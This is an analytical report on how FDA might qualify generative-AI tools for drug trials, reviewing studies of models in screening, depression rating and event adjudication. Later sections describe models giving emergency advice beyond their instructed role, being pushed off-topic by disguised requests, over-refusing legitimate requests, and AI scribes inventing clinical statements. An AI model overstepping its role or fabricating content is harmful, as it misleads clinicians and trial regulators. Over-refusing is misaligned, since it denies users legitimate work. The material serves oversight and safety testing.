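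The device center's grid and the drug center's risk matrix would rate a tool like Interview Rater differently, though Covington calls them conceptually similar. Interview Rater doesn't direct anyone's actions, so it would rank low on the grid's activity axis. But if a sponsor used it alone to measure a trial's main outcome, its model influence on the drug center's matrix would be as high as possible. The drug center's matrix suits qualification better because a drug development tool does harm mostly by misleading the people who judge the drug.

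The assessment would begin with benchmarking, meaning standardized tests outside the clinic. The device center lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The table below describes the elements, following Innolitics, and its last column applies them to Interview Rater.

| Element | What the tests would probe | Relevance to Interview Rater |
|---|---|---|
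| Recognizing danger and escalating | Missed emergencies and false alarms | Low, since the interviewer handles any danger to the patient |
| Staying in scope | Manipulation, drift in long conversations, refusing too often | High, especially refusals |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence | High, when an interview skips a topic |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions | Only knowledge of the scale |
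| Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions | Partial, since the interviewer asks the questions |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses, unit conversions | None |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, users' overreliance | Only overreliance by the second rater |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs | High |
| Performance in subgroups | Dialects, accents, literacy | High |
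| Agentic competence | Planning, tool errors, human checkpoints | None |

Benchmarks cannot show how a device will do with real patients and busy staff, so the center would add clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor:

1. **Retrospective evaluation** on real patient data. The requestor could run Interview Rater on interviews from a finished trial.
2. **Shadow deployment**, in which the device runs during real work but nobody acts on its output. The system could score interviews in a current trial while the sponsor relies on human ratings.
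3. **Standardized patients**, who are trained actors. An actor can play the same moderately depressed person for ten interviewers.
4. **Clinician adjudication**, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. **A prospective study**, sometimes with randomization.

Shadow deployment fits drug trials unusually well because sponsors already record many of the interviews and pay trained people to score them. Running the system alongside these raters would put no patient at risk. The hard part would be persuading companies to share the results with the requestor.

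The center is also considering two standards for comparison, either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). For Interview Rater, the panel is the better choice. The system is being built because the median rater is unreliable, so sponsors would gain little beyond lower costs if it only matched that rater.

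The paper can be criticized as a guide to evidence. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz also points out that the center does not discuss how companies should set the requirements that would determine pass marks, and that sample sizes remain unsettled. Covington adds that the center does not say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring. However, FDA states that the paper communicates no expectations about evidence.

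The device center asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. That approach would be hard to carry over to qualification. A device has a manufacturer that can do the monitoring, but once FDA qualifies a tool, any sponsor can use it, and sponsors have been slow to share what they learned from using the qualified kidney markers. A requestor should therefore expect to supply most of its evidence before qualification.

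### Competency or specific tasks?

The device center received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports the two-axis grid in principle but objects to the idea of competency. It worries that the word implies that a device has a general, human-like ability. It wants FDA to judge how a device performs under defined conditions of use and to avoid "broad claims of generalized 'competency'". Under its proposal, companies would identify the clinical tasks a device has to perform, where it performs them reliably and where it doesn't, and what uncertainty remains.

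The two sides are closer than this suggests. The device center would test the finished product for its intended use and choose benchmark elements to suit that use. The Chamber's example tasks, such as gathering information from patients and recognizing when to escalate, look much like items on the center's list.

They do disagree about how far good results on one set of tests justify trust in untested cases. An exam for doctors can be fairly short because everyone who takes it has been through medical school and will go on to supervised practice, and licensing bodies know from long experience what a pass means. An AI model has no such background. An early version of ChatGPT had reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam by 2023, as Digital Health Insights reports, but few people would have trusted it with patients on that basis. Models have improved enormously since then, but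 passing a general exam still doesn't show a sponsor how consistently a system scores interviews.

For qualification, the Chamber has the stronger argument, because a finding of general competency would not supply the specific interpretation that section 507 requires, however well the model did. The device center's main reason for an exam is that nobody can test enough inputs and outputs, but this applies less to a narrow tool. Patients can say anything in an interview, but Interview Rater can return only nine scores, each with a passage that software can check against the transcript. A requestor can draw a representative sample of interviews and compare the scores with an expert panel's, which is the traditional method the center thought impractical for open-ended devices.

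The center's list is still useful as a record of ways a generative system can fail, including some that a requestor used to older software might not think to test. The center's interest in independent evaluators could help even more. Arnold & Porter reports that the center is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test datasets and run parts of an assessment. In drug development, a nonprofit such as the Critical Path Institute, instead of the requestor, could keep the shared set of scored interviews, run each new system on them, and publish only the results, so that developers could not train on the recordings.

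## How do general-purpose models perform in the trial tasks they might be qualified for?

Interview Rater is imaginary, but researchers have tested real language models on similar work. The best evidence covers screening patients for trials, rating depression and anxiety from interviews, and adjudicating endpoints, which means deciding whether a suspected heart attack, stroke or death meets a trial's definition. Of these, only screening has been tested in published randomized trials. Stronger models have since replaced nearly all the tested models, so a low score is weak evidence about what a current model could do. Flaws in a study's design matter more for qualification, because a better model would not fix them.

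### Screening patients for a trial

Trial staff find participants by reading medical records and checking each patient against the entry criteria. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a test of whether a language model could speed this up. Researchers at the Boston hospital group randomized 4,476 patients who might fit a heart failure trial. Staff read the records as usual for half the patients, while for the rest a tool called RECTIFIER checked the notes against the criteria and staff briefly reviewed the patients it marked as eligible. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, a set of slides by one of the investigators (Blood, 2025), staff spent equal hours on each group.

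Staff found 458 eligible patients in the AI group and 284 in the other group. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports rates of 20.4% and 12.7%, with a hazard ratio of 1.78, so staff confirmed eligible patients about 78% faster with the tool. The AI group enrolled 35 patients and the other group 19. The ratio of those counts is 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.05 to 3.2, so the tool could have increased enrollment only slightly or roughly tripled it.

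The advantage seems to have come from speed rather than better judgment. In Blood's breakdown by demographic group, 22.4% of white patients were eligible with AI and 21.6% without, and the figures for men and women are about as close. The most likely explanation is that these percentages cover only the charts that staff finished, and that they finished more with the tool. FDA would also want to know how many eligible patients the model missed, but the trial cannot show this because staff reviewed only the patients it had marked as eligible. Blood's slides also don't specify which version of the model the trial used.

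An earlier test against expert reviewers is better evidence of accuracy. According to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a review article, RECTIFIER's accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria, while study staff's ranged from 91.7% to 100%. But a system that does well on single criteria can still reach many wrong verdicts on patients' eligibility. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, another review, reports that a screening system called TrialGPT judged 87.3% of criteria correctly. If a trial had ten criteria and errors were independent, TrialGPT would get all ten right for only 26% of patients. Real errors cluster, and many don't change the verdict, but a requestor should still report results per patient.

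Parikh, Kolla and Beothy ran a study closer to what a regulator would want. Their registered randomized trial, published in 2026, tested whether staff with AI were at least as accurate as staff alone on the charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Accuracy was 76.5% with AI and 71.1% without, a significant improvement, but the time per chart barely changed (37.4 and 37.8 minutes). The researchers also saw automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's mistakes. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* adds that the AI alone was less accurate than the human reviewers, and that the company Mendel.ai funded the study. The AI was a "neurosymbolic" language model, which combines a neural network with explicit rules, so the result is only indirect evidence about general-purpose models.

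Rosenthal (2025) reports much larger time savings in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, where AI-written explanations cut the manual review of a case from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. That is too short to reread a cancer patient's chart, so the reviewer must be checking the explanation. If the model overlooked a line about an earlier treatment, the reviewer would probably miss it too.

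Performance can also vary a lot between trials. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 breast cancer cases. The model found between none and all of the eligible patients, depending on the trial. Only 19 of the 124 patients were eligible for any trial, so the result for each trial is based on few patients. Even so, "screening patients for breast cancer trials" looks too broad for a context of use, and a requestor would have to test samples of both trial protocols and patients.

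Screening may need qualification the least of these tasks. FDA's draft guidance excludes office work that doesn't affect patients or study results, and a first pass through the records is close to such work if an investigator confirms every patient.

### Rating depression from interviews

The company behind AI-COA, the depression and anxiety tool in FDA's ISTAND program, has also tested general-purpose models using text alone. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) had five models score transcripts of 204 interviews on the Hamilton depression and anxiety scales. For each symptom, a separate copy of the model searched the transcript, wrote a justification and chose a score. The researchers left out three items that depend on seeing the patient, such as restlessness.

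They tried two sets of instructions for rating depression. The extended set added experts' rules for awkward cases, such as ignoring insomnia with an obvious outside cause. The table gives each model's absolute agreement with the human ratings, where 1 means identical scores.

| Model | Depression, basic instructions | Depression, extended instructions | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.915 |
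| DeepSeek R1 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.926 |
| GPT OSS | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.209 |

These are strong results for models with no special training, but they also support qualifying a whole configured system. The extended instructions improved the performance of two models, worsened that of two and left one unchanged. Using transcripts from the same interviews, Llama rated depression reasonably well but anxiety very poorly, with an average error of 16.6 points on anxiety.

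As a submission to FDA, the study would have several gaps. Its tables have no confidence intervals. With 204 interviews, an agreement of 0.844 has an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.88. The abstract reports agreement of 0.877 with the extended instructions, but in the results table that number is a correlation, and the highest agreement is 0.844. The paper calls one model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some places and Claude Sonnet 4 in others, whereas a requestor would have to identify one fixed version. The results are broken down by dataset but not by age, sex or accent.

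The researchers set targets that were easy to meet. Agreement only had to be significantly better than zero, and with 204 interviews a correlation of about 0.14 would pass. Error only had to show no significant difference from the human scores, which is easier to achieve with fewer interviews. A requestor would have to meet a margin fixed in advance, as PathAI had to.

It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement between the models and the human raters came from the models' errors. Raters had to reach a reliability of 0.8 in training. If their ratings in the study were that reliable, even a perfect model would correlate only √0.8, or 0.89, with them. Claude reached 0.85 with the basic instructions, so it might be much closer to the truth than that figure suggests. But this calculation assumes that the human's and the model's errors are unrelated, and they may not be, because the model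 scored an interview that a human rater had conducted. If the interviewer never asked about guilt, both scores would be less accurate.

Vail and colleagues had a senior rater with 13 years' experience rescore the interviews with the largest discrepancies, without seeing the earlier scores. The AI's scores differed from the senior rater's by 22 points in total, and the original raters' scores differed by 26. This suggests that the human scores were no better than the AI's in disputed cases. The four-point gap over the whole batch is only weak evidence that the AI was better.

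Agreement also depends on how much severity varies among the patients in the sample. Suppose a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If patients' true scores have a standard deviation of 7, reliability is 49/(49 + 9), or 0.84. If they have a standard deviation of 4, it is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. Depression trials usually admit only people above a minimum score, which narrows the range, while the ADAPTS interviews ran from very mild to severe cases. Of the 204 interviews, 121 came from eating disorder services and 83 from a depression study, which is closer to a drug trial. With the basic instructions, Gemini's agreement was 0.888 on the first group and 0.645 on the second. The second group's human scores also came from single raters, so noise in those scores may explain some of the drop.

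The same company is running a trial, NCT06923995, that should help to separate the interview from the rating. According to Aafjes, 120 adults with depression each have one interview with a human and one with an AI at the start, in random order, and then repeat both later in the reverse order. Because the AI conducts its own interview, it isn't limited by what the human interviewer left out.

Aafjes expected results in the first quarter of 2026, but Clinical Trials Finder's *Expansion and Evaluation of AI-generated Clinical Assessment* still listed the trial as recruiting in June, and the company does not appear to have published results since. According to PlainTrial, the primary outcome is how well the model's depression scores match human raters' scores. One stated aim is to collect data to improve the model, and interviews used for that can't also serve as an independent test. The trial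 also excludes heavy smokers, people with chronic pain and people who have had Botox, presumably because AI-COA analyzes voices and faces. A context of use would need the same exclusions until someone supplied more evidence.

The company also plans a larger study with 650 patients and a consensus of independent human raters as the reference, according to Veeva's *Pivotal US Clinical Validation of AI-COA for Depression and Anxiety*. If agreement were 0.80, the confidence interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.83, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for 120 patients. The study will include people in remission, which is sensible because some trial patients recover, but this also widens the range of scores, which raises the agreement figure.

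### Deciding whether an event counts

In large heart trials, a committee of physicians reads the records of each suspected event and decides whether it counts. Trial records are confidential, so a language model is unlikely to have seen them in training. That makes old trials a good source of independent test data.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1-mini to adjudicate events from PARADISE-MI, a trial of 5,661 heart attack patients. A smaller model, trained on events that people had already adjudicated, estimated how confident to be in each decision. The intervals below are calculated from the counts.

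| Suspected event | Number | Agreement with committee (95% interval) | Share rated confident | Agreement when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 455 | 86% (83–89) | 69% | 97% |
| Heart attack | 659 | 76% (73–79) | 46% | 89% |
| Stroke | 167 | 84% (78–89) | 81% | 88% |

The system could settle most deaths by itself, but it was unsure about more than half of the possible heart attacks.

In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4 with their own system, ADAPT-CEC. They had trained ADAPT-CEC on one trial and adapted it to another, EUCLID, with 20 examples of each kind of event. They also tested a hybrid in which people decided the 30% of events where ADAPT-CEC's confidence was lowest. The study covered 13,885 suspected events.

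| Method | Real endpoints classified correctly | Non-endpoints classified correctly | EUCLID hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | reference | reference | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| Hybrid | 95.6% | 99.6% | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) |
| ADAPT-CEC | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 99.8% | 1.06 (0.95–1.19) |

Part of the hybrid's lead comes from how it was scored. The reference was human adjudication, and the hybrid apparently used those same human decisions for the hardest 30% of events, so it would be counted as correct on all of them. A new committee would sometimes disagree with the original one, so a fair test would send those events to different physicians.

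Both groups of researchers point out that the AI's decisions left the trial's hazard ratio nearly unchanged. This offers limited reassurance, because neither trial showed a clear difference between its treatments. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients on placebo and 100 of 1,000 on a drug have a real event, a ratio of 0.67. If an adjudicator misses a fifth of these events and wrongly adds 30 to each group, the counts become 150 and 110, and the ratio rises to 0.73. If the drug did nothing and both groups had 150 events, the same errors would leave the ratio at 1. PARADISE-MI, with a ratio of 0.90, is a slightly harder test than EUCLID. A requestor should test the model on trials in which the drug clearly worked.

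A hybrid also depends on identifying the doubtful cases, and a model's stated confidence is a mediocre guide to them. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026) examined this for a related task, working out which rounds of treatment cancer patients had received. To bring the error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients if cases were chosen at random, 62.2% if they were chosen by the model's stated confidence, and 44.6% if they were chosen using clinicians' earlier decisions.

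A well-argued explanation is not good evidence of a correct decision. Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 decide whether deaths in Eli Lilly's trials were cardiovascular. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A second language model scored GPT-4's reasoning for 100 patients at 0.98 for logical consistency but 0.31 for getting the timeline right.

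A model can agree closely with professionals and still miss many cases, as a Chinese heart trial shows. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, trained a small model to read the transcripts of 1,046 follow-up calls. On whether the patient had had surgery, it agreed with professionals who listened to the recordings 92.1% of the time. A committee with access to medical records identified the patients who had had the procedure in question, an invasive scan of the heart's arteries. The model found only 65.0% of them (interval 56.4 to 73.6), and the professionals found 64.2%. Callers had asked about "surgery" because patients might not know the procedure's name, so part of the information was probably never in the calls, and a better model would not have helped much.

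### Small models that do as well

Shi and colleagues also compared their model with larger ones. Theirs was Qwen2-7B, a general-purpose model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) on scored calls.

| Model | Agreement with the listeners (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 93.7% (93.1–94.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 86.1% (85.1–87.0) |
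| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 85.7% (84.6–86.6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (February 2025) | 84.0% (83.0–85.0) |
| Qwen2-7B, no extra training | 72.5% (71.3–73.7) |

Some of the small model's lead probably comes from learning the scorers' conventions, such as when to write "uncertain" and when "not mentioned". On clear yes-or-no answers, Claude did about as well, with a sensitivity of 95.7% against the small model's 97.5% and a specificity of 96.1% against 95.0%. The small model may also have benefited from having training and test calls from the same three hospitals. Even so, it did at least as well as models many times its size.

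The researchers also ran GPT-4 on one hospital's calls at three different dates. Its specificity was 90.8% in September 2023, 80.8% in January 2024 and 97.5% in April 2025. Results from any one of those months would not have described the tool that sponsors got later. A requestor can avoid this problem by storing and running the model itself.

Screening studies provide similar but weaker evidence. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* covered 85 patients and 341 patient-trial pairs. The small Mistral-7B found 92.2% of eligible matches, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4.5 and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model can raise this figure just by accepting more patients, so it doesn't show which model screens best. In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) adapted open-weight models that run on a single graphics processor. These reached 81.0% and 81.9%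 accuracy, compared with 81.3% for a proprietary online service. The differences were within the margin of error, but all 50 test patients were synthetic.

A small fine-tuned model addresses several of the earlier objections because the requestor can lock it, copy it for every sponsor and keep it running. A large general-purpose model's main advantage is that it can start a new task without scored examples, but qualification removes most of that advantage because validating either kind of model requires a set of expert-scored cases. A requestor who has those cases can usually set some aside for training, and ADAPT-CEC needed only 20 per endpoint to adapt to a new trial. To be worth choosing, the large model would then have to be clearly more accurate than the small one on the same cases.

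## Can a model qualified for one use be kept to that use?

A requestor that stores its own copy of a model can keep the model from changing, but it can't control how people use it. Scope creep, the gradual widening of a tool's use beyond its qualified context, can happen in two ways. People can use the tool in a new context, for example by using a depression rater validated in adults on teenagers. The system can also go beyond its task while people use it as intended, for example when software that summarizes interviews adds a diagnosis. Older tools have only the first problem. A blood test for GLDH, for example, returns only a number.

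### Reuse is legal, but it isn't qualified

A sponsor can use a qualified tool outside its context without breaking a rule. FDA's 2020 guidance treats this like the use of an unqualified tool, so the sponsor needs the review division's agreement, and other sponsors can't rely on that agreement. Sponsors can still draw on the evidence behind qualified tools, because FDA publishes it.

Suppose FDA had qualified Interview Rater, the imaginary system that scores depression from interview transcripts, for adults aged 18 to 64. A sponsor testing a drug in people over 70 could run a small study in that age group and ask the review division to accept the scores. That is a reasonable way to extend a tool's use. Uses that no review division examines are more worrying. A company might use the scores to decide which dose to abandon, or a clinic might use them to decide which patients need a psychiatrist.

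General-purpose models are very easy to reuse. Using GLDH in a new population requires blood samples from that population, whereas applying a language model to a new disease may require only a new sentence in its instructions. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, gives the example of one foundation model that identifies tumor tissue on a biopsy image and also powers a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

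### Total kidney volume, from enrollment to endpoint

FDA and EMA both qualified total kidney volume for choosing trial patients whose polycystic kidney disease is likely to get worse. Drug companies also wanted to use it as an endpoint, reasoning that a drug that slows kidney growth probably protects the kidneys.

That theory needs its own evidence, because a marker can predict who will get worse without showing whether a drug helps. In a trial of 433 patients published in 2010, the drug everolimus slowed kidney growth, at least in the first year. But patients who took it lost slightly more kidney function over two years than those on placebo (8.9 against 7.7 points of filtration rate, a difference that could be due to chance).

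Another drug, tolvaptan, did better. In a three-year trial of 1,445 patients, the kidneys grew 2.8% a year on tolvaptan and 5.5% on placebo, and kidney function also declined more slowly on tolvaptan. FDA still declined to approve it in 2013, partly because it can injure the liver, but approved it in 2018 after a second large trial had measured kidney function as its main outcome.

FDA now lists total kidney volume in its public table of surrogate endpoints as a measure that could support accelerated approval in this disease. In 2025 Regulus Therapeutics said that FDA had agreed to a plan for its phase 3 trial in which the company would seek accelerated approval based on kidney volume at 12 months and full approval based on kidney function at 24 months.

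The marker's use did widen, partly because of results from drug trials, but its qualification still covers only enrollment. The larger role depends on what FDA and each sponsor agree on, and in Regulus's case a direct measure of kidney function follows a year later as a check. An AI rater could move from secondary to primary endpoints in the same way, but the trials supplying the new evidence would also need to have used the same version of the system.

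### A memory scale in the wrong patients

Reuse went less well for the ADAS-Cog, the standard test of thinking and memory in Alzheimer's trials. Psychiatrists and psychologists designed it in the early 1980s for people who already had dementia. Its 11 parts include recalling words, naming objects and following simple commands. Total scores run from 0 to 70, and higher scores mean worse impairment.

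Companies later began to test drugs in people with mild cognitive impairment, an earlier stage, and many kept using the ADAS-Cog. Most of these patients can name objects and follow commands well. They get full or nearly full marks on most parts of the test, so a drug could help them noticeably and hardly change the total. Researchers have since added harder tasks, such as recalling the words after a delay, and recent trials often use versions with 13 or 14 parts.

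The old version of the scale still produced a plausible total for every patient, so a trial's staff could not have told from an individual score that they were using it on the wrong people. An AI rater would have the same problem, perhaps worse, because a language model can return a plausible score for almost any transcript.

### Off-label prescribing

Doctors put drugs to new uses in much the same way. Once FDA has approved a drug for one condition, US doctors may prescribe it for others, and by the usual estimate about one prescription in five is off-label. Good evidence supports some of these uses, but many lack it. The drug's maker generally may not promote off-label uses.

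A sponsor that wants to base a claim on a drug development tool has to show the tool's results to an FDA review division, which can reject them, while nobody at FDA reviews an off-label prescription. But FDA has less control over how a tool is promoted, because section 507 has no limits like those on promoting drugs for off-label uses. Device law would probably apply if the owner of Interview Rater advertised it for diagnosing patients, but section 507 would not stop the owner from recommending it for every psychiatric trial.

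The comparison also fails when the system itself goes outside its scope. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label chooses that use and can be held responsible for it, but when a model gives advice it was never meant to give, there may be no such person.

### Credit for the rest of the model

If FDA qualified a system built on a well-known language model, the model's developer could truthfully say that an FDA-qualified tool runs on it. Some buyers would probably take this as an endorsement of the model.

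In the ADAPTS study, Llama 4 Scout's depression scores agreed well with human raters' scores, but its anxiety scores from the same interviews were nearly useless. Qualifying the model to score depression would have been no reason to trust it to score anxiety, let alone to give advice on side effects.

It is hard to know how many buyers would make this mistake, but people already trust these models in roles that nobody has validated. The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies health care safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer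 use of health AI chatbots*.

FDA could help by qualifying "Interview Rater 1.0" and keeping the language model's name out of the headline. The name would still have to appear in the technical description, because sponsors need to know which version FDA evaluated.

### Can instructions keep a model in its role?

The simplest way to limit a language model is to tell it what not to do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether this works. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a clinician's judgment in a doctor's office, but not to replace it or give specific directives, especially in an emergency. FDA uses similar criteria to decide whether decision support software is a medical device.

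The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, followed by advice on an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, in five medical settings, each repeated five times. The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024) reports that none of the final answers on preventive care broke the rules, but in the emergencies all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's did. A further request, designed to get the models to break the rules, succeeded less often than describing the emergency.

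These results are a little less damning than they look. Five scenarios are a small sample, however often they are repeated, and an emergency is where keeping a model to its role makes the least sense. Failing to mention epinephrine for a patient in anaphylaxis is a worse fault than leaving the role. But out-of-role advice can also be bad. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, yet the preprint's table lists aspirin as Llama-3's recommendation for stroke, anaphylaxis and opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

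### Newer models

Both models date from May 2024, and the best later ones stay in role much more reliably. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, including a medical scheduler, listing what each should do and what it had to refuse. They then sent legitimate requests, plainly off-topic questions, and off-topic questions disguised as legitimate ones. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of legitimate requests that a model answered and the average share of off-topic questions that it refused. The table gives the English-language results.

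| Model | Legitimate requests answered | Plainly off-topic questions refused | Combined score, including disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 24 |

GPT-5 lost most of its points on the disguised questions. The researchers also found ways to get the strongest models to answer off-topic questions. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient.

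The first two models have almost the same combined score, but their errors differ in ways a sponsor would notice. Suppose a trial's scheduling assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are off-topic. At the rates in the table, Claude would wrongly refuse about 19 legitimate messages and answer about 10 off-topic ones. Gemini would refuse about 510 legitimate messages and answer almost none of the off-topic ones. A requestor should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

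Although an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model scored slightly higher than a version about 30 times its size, small models generally did badly. This weakens the case for building a qualified tool on a small model, at least if only instructions keep it to its task.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. Llama-3.3 (70B), acting as a human resources assistant, at first refused 99.6% of plainly off-topic questions, but only 53% right after it had answered a disguised one. A system like Interview Rater should therefore start each interview with an empty memory, so that a lapse in one does not affect the next.

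The off-topic questions came from a general-knowledge exam, so the test was probably easier than real use. A scheduling assistant should easily recognize that a mathematics problem is off-topic. Trial staff are more likely to ask whether a patient who missed a visit can skip a dose. That question is much closer to scheduling, and answering it could do more harm.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the assistant's role after each message. This raised Llama-3.3's combined score from 54 to 95. But the same reminder caused Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to refuse 43% of legitimate requests, up from 3%, and lowered its combined score. A fix that works for one model may therefore not work for its successor.

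A second model can check that the first stays within its permitted use. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a Google system that interviews patients but leaves medical advice to a physician. Its developers call instruction-following alone "an insufficient safeguard", partly because worried patients will ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A separate agent checks every reply for individualized advice and rewrites it if necessary, making at most three attempts to avoid keeping the patient waiting.

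### Drift that nobody asked for

In all of these tests, someone asks for something. TORTUS, a British company, has measured how often a system goes beyond its role without being asked. The company sells an AI scribe that transcribes consultations and uses a language model to draft clinical notes for clinicians to review. TORTUS presents the scribe as a tool for documentation, not for deciding on diagnosis or treatment.

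TORTUS published its results in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of reports by companies working with the UK's medicines and devices regulator. TORTUS counted a note as drifting if at least one statement had no support in the consultation and could affect a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. One note, for example, stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which nobody had said. That could lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease.

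TORTUS tested two safeguards. An input filter screens anything the clinician types into a free-text box, and an output check compares the draft with the transcript and removes or corrects unsupported statements.

| Safeguards | Simulated consultations with drift | Real consultations with drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Input filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Output check only | 13% | 17% |
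| Both | 10% | 20% |

In real consultations, only the output check had a statistically significant effect. The simulated consultations included typed requests meant to push the scribe out of its role, and real clinicians seldom make such requests. A requestor that tested its safeguards only against deliberate misuse could therefore put its effort into the wrong one.

Drift rates are higher for whole notes than for single passages because each note contains many passages. With both safeguards on, just over 1% of the passages in a real note showed drift. But if a note has 18 passages, each with an independent 1.2% chance of drifting, the chance that at least one drifts is about 20% (1 − 0.988^18).

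The figures are best treated as rough, because TORTUS was testing its own product and another language model decided which statements could matter. The third category, any other effect on clinical decisions, is also very broad. It accounted for most of the drift in the simulated notes with both safeguards on, while diagnoses and prescriptions were involved in about 1% of notes or fewer.

Still, drug trial staff often take a patient's history from clinical notes, so an invented statement about asbestos could end up in the trial's data or keep someone out of the trial.

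MHRA's collection also distinguishes faults from designed features. If a scribe invents content, its maker should treat this as a safety risk, monitor it and reduce it. If the maker designs the scribe to organize or prioritize information in ways that guide clinical decisions, the product may have gained a new purpose. In a qualified tool, invented content would be a defect, while guiding clinical decisions by design would be a new context of use. The distinction is less clear when a maker notices that users like an unplanned behavior and leaves it in.

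### FDA's proposed test of scope

Staying in scope is one competency that FDA's device center might test. Innolitics reports that a device would fail if it left its role or refused too much. Without the rule on refusals, a device could pass by refusing everything.

Gradual drift needs its own tests because each step can look harmless. Arnold & Porter describes a conversational tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. Innolitics says FDA would judge such tools on realistic conversations and would not consider an instruction to act less directive because "talk to your doctor" follows it. Numan, a company with an AI coach for people on weight-loss treatment, reached a similar view in its report for MHRA. Participants in its workshop thought a disclaimer was unlikely to be enough if the product encouraged people to rely on its interpretation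 of their health.

A scope test for Interview Rater would be different, because the system doesn't converse with users. The requestor would need two sets of transcripts. One would hold difficult but legitimate interviews, in which patients talk about suicide, drug use or violence, and the system should score all of them. The other would hold interviews it should reject, such as a recording that stops halfway, a conversation in Spanish, or an interview that doesn't follow the standard guide.

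### What a sponsor can lock down

Software and procedures can enforce limits that instructions can't. For Interview Rater, the main ones would be these:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted inputs.** The software accepts only transcripts of the standard interview. | Typed questions, and medical records that the system should not see | A proper transcript from a patient outside the tested population |
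| **Fixed output format.** The software passes on nine scores with quotations and discards the rest. | Diagnoses, treatment advice and conversation | A well-formed score that means nothing |
| **Access control.** Only trained staff on registered trials have accounts. | Use by outsiders | Use by authorized staff for another purpose |
| **Logging.** The system records every input and output. | Misuse that goes unnoticed for years, if someone reads the log | What people do with the scores after exporting them |
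| **Human sign-off.** A trained rater accepts or replaces each score. | Some of the errors | Errors the rater overlooks, and reuse the rater approves of |

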